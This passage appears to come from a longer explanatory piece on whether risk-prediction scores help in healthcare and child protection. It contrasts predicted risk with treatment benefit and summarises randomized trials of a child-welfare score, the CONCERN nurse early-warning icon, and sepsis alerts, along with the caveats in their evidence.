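A score that gives these groups 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90 is perfectly calibrated for untreated patients. If a hospital can treat only 100 people and starts with those at highest risk, it will prevent 2 deaths instead of the 20 it could prevent by treating the middle group. If a death counts as 100 units of harm and a treatment counts as 5, only the middle group is worth treating, and no single risk threshold selects only that group.

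Risk is a good guide to benefit when treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks prevents ten among 100 people with a 40 percent risk, but only one among 100 people with a 4 percent risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention cholesterol-lowering drugs as a treatment expected to help high-risk patients most.

Where a patient's risk may not indicate how much treatment would help, they recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment, or the effect of treatment directly. These models need large randomized trials with detailed patient data, or observational records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They are also harder to check, because a hospital can compare a predicted risk with what happened but never sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice.

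An experiment could help separate these explanations. Staff would first record their own forecasts, which would show whether the score adds anything to their judgment. The hospital or school would then offer help to randomly chosen people at every score level. If nobody benefited, it would need to offer better help. If only people with middling scores benefited, it would need to change how it chooses whom to help.

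### Trials in which a score helped

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a score does good by randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a similar trial in child protection. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide each weekday which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

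Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, because it was only just statistically significant and the researchers had specified the six components in advance but not how to combine them.

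The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The score relied mostly on a family's past contact with the agency and did not use the current allegation, which the workers could see. Their training had covered this difference. A clear allegation of sexual abuse required an investigation even if the family had no history, while a long history did not justify one if the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect.

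Grimon and Mills suggest that workers used the score as information about risk and judged for themselves where another investigation would make a difference. Notes from the team meetings fit this explanation but can't prove it. The researchers also estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse. That estimate comes from statistical modeling, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group without human decision-makers.

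Workers could have looked up nearly everything that went into the score. Someone who had time to read and weigh it all would have gained little from the score, but a team with a few minutes per family apparently gained something. This complicates the explanation that staff "already knew", since they may have had access to the information without having time to use it. Calibration probably mattered little here, because the teams seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20, even though the display also included the probability of removal.

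A hospital trial also found a benefit from information that some of the staff already had. Worried nurses often check a patient more frequently, but doctors may not notice the pattern in the records. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a model that turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon for the whole team. They randomized 74 hospital units and analyzed 60,893 stays. The risk of death was 36 percent lower in units with the icon (95 percent interval 22 to 47 percent), with 181 deaths in 33,024 stays compared with 265 in 27,869 in units without it.

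That reduction may be overstated. The analysis followed each patient only until the first of several events, including an unplanned transfer to intensive care, so it did not count deaths after such a transfer. These transfers were 25 percent more likely with the icon. Earlier transfers may have saved lives, but they may also have removed some deaths from the count.

A score can help more easily when staff already know what to do and need to do it sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Thai hospital. The alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent. In an American trial with 598 patients, a warning flag that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from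 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the following four weeks, patients in the flag group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients.
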